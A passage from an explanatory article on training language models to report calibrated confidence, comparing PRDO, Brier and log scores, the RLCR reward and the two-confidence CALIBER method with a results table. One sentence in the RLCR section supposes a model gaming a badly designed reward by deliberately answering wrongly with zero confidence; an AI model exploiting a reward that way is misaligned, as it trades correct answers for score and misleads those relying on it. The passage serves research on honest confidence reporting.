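The penalty that limits changes to the reasoning may be part of the cause. Removing it raised PRDO's accuracy on GSM8K answers to 83.0% and improved its ranking there, but worsened the same model's ranking on MMLU-Pro. The accuracy gap also disappeared when the models could reason for up to 2,048 tokens, although many rationales reached even that limit.

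For Qwen3-1.7B, PRDO and reward training did not differ in accuracy, Brier score or ranking. About 93% of verdicts were correct with either method. With PRDO, 92.3% of the wrong verdicts still had a probability of at least 0.99, so it did not prevent saturation here.

The Brier score itself may explain this. The training signal on the logit gap is the slope of the loss. When a wrong verdict has a probability of 0.999, that slope is about 0.002 for the Brier score, which is a squared error, and about 1 for the log score. Training with the Brier score therefore barely corrects a saturated readout, even when the verdict is wrong. Gao and colleagues did not test this explanation, but on this task, training with the log score produced less saturation, a better ranking and a better Brier score than training with the Brier score.

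### Training a model to state its confidence

Another approach leaves the verdict token alone and trains the confidence that the model writes out. Damani and colleagues introduced reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR) in 2025. The model reasons, answers and states a confidence C between 0 and 1. Its reward is

R = y − (C − y)²

where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has a 70% chance of being correct, stating 0.7 gives an expected reward of 0.49 and stating 1 gives 0.40. The model also has a reason to choose its best answer. With an honest confidence, an answer that has a probability p of being correct earns p² on average. Without the first y in the formula, a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 would earn the highest possible reward.

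A model can score well on this reward without learning much about individual answers. After RLCR training on Gao and colleagues' true-or-false task, Qwen3-0.6B stated confidences that were close to its overall accuracy but almost useless for separating right verdicts from wrong ones, much like those of the imaginary model Z in the first section.

Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, train two stated confidences. The model writes one before it reasons and the other after it has answered, and each has its own target:

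- Before reasoning, the target is the share of the model's sampled answers to that question that are correct.
- After answering, the target is 1 if this particular answer is correct and 0 if it is not.

The earlier number corresponds to P(IK) and the later one to P(True). The two targets also fit the rule for changes in belief, because the share of correct answers is the average of the later targets. If a model matched both targets perfectly, its later confidence would not be predictably higher or lower than its earlier confidence.

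Training both at once let the more variable rewards outweigh the reward for the earlier confidence, which varied little because every sampled answer to a question has the same earlier target. Finlay and colleagues solved this by first training the earlier confidence alone, for 400 of the 500 steps with a 7-billion-parameter model and for 100 steps with a 30-billion-parameter one.

The table gives the results on mathematics problems with numerical answers. Confidence here means the number stated after the answer.

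| Training | 7B: correct | 7B: ECE | 7B: AUROC | 30B: correct | 30B: ECE | 30B: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output format only | 76.1% | 0.208 | 0.644 | 75.1% | 0.137 | 0.609 |
| Reward for correct answers | 78.9% | 0.211 | 0.502 | 83.3% | 0.162 | 0.528 |
| RLCR | 78.6% | 0.092 | 0.753 | 82.6% | 0.029 | 0.807 |
| CALIBER | 78.0% | 0.028 | 0.806 | 81.7% | 0.022 | 0.797 |

Training with a reward for correctness alone left stated confidence almost useless for telling correct answers from incorrect ones, so this reward harms stated confidence as well as token probabilities. Both calibration rewards, RLCR and CALIBER, fixed this with little loss of accuracy. CALIBER was clearly better than RLCR for the smaller model, but the two were nearly equal for the larger one. The researchers chose the checkpoints using these same problems, which may make the results look somewhat better than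 they are.

Results on other kinds of questions are a fairer test, because the researchers did not use them to choose checkpoints. The 7-billion-parameter model's ECE on trivia was 0.082 with CALIBER and 0.161 with RLCR. On SimpleQA, where the model was right 5% of the time, its ECE was 0.296 with CALIBER and 0.546 with RLCR. The model was therefore much less overconfident on SimpleQA with CALIBER than with RLCR, but still far from calibrated.

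Finlay and colleagues swapped the targets to check whether the choice of targets mattered. On the mathematics problems, the smaller model did about as well with the swapped targets. On the three other question sets, both models had a higher ECE with them, so matching each target to what the model has seen so far seems to help most on unfamiliar questions.

The rationale also changed the smaller model's stated confidence in the right direction on those three sets. After the model reasoned and answered, its confidence rose by an average of 5.0 percentage points when the answer was right and fell by 3.6 points when it was wrong. These changes are small, but answer-token probabilities usually rise whether the answer is right or wrong. Finlay and colleagues did not measure the token probabilities, so it is unclear whether training the stated confidence would also make the probability of a verdict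 token less extreme.
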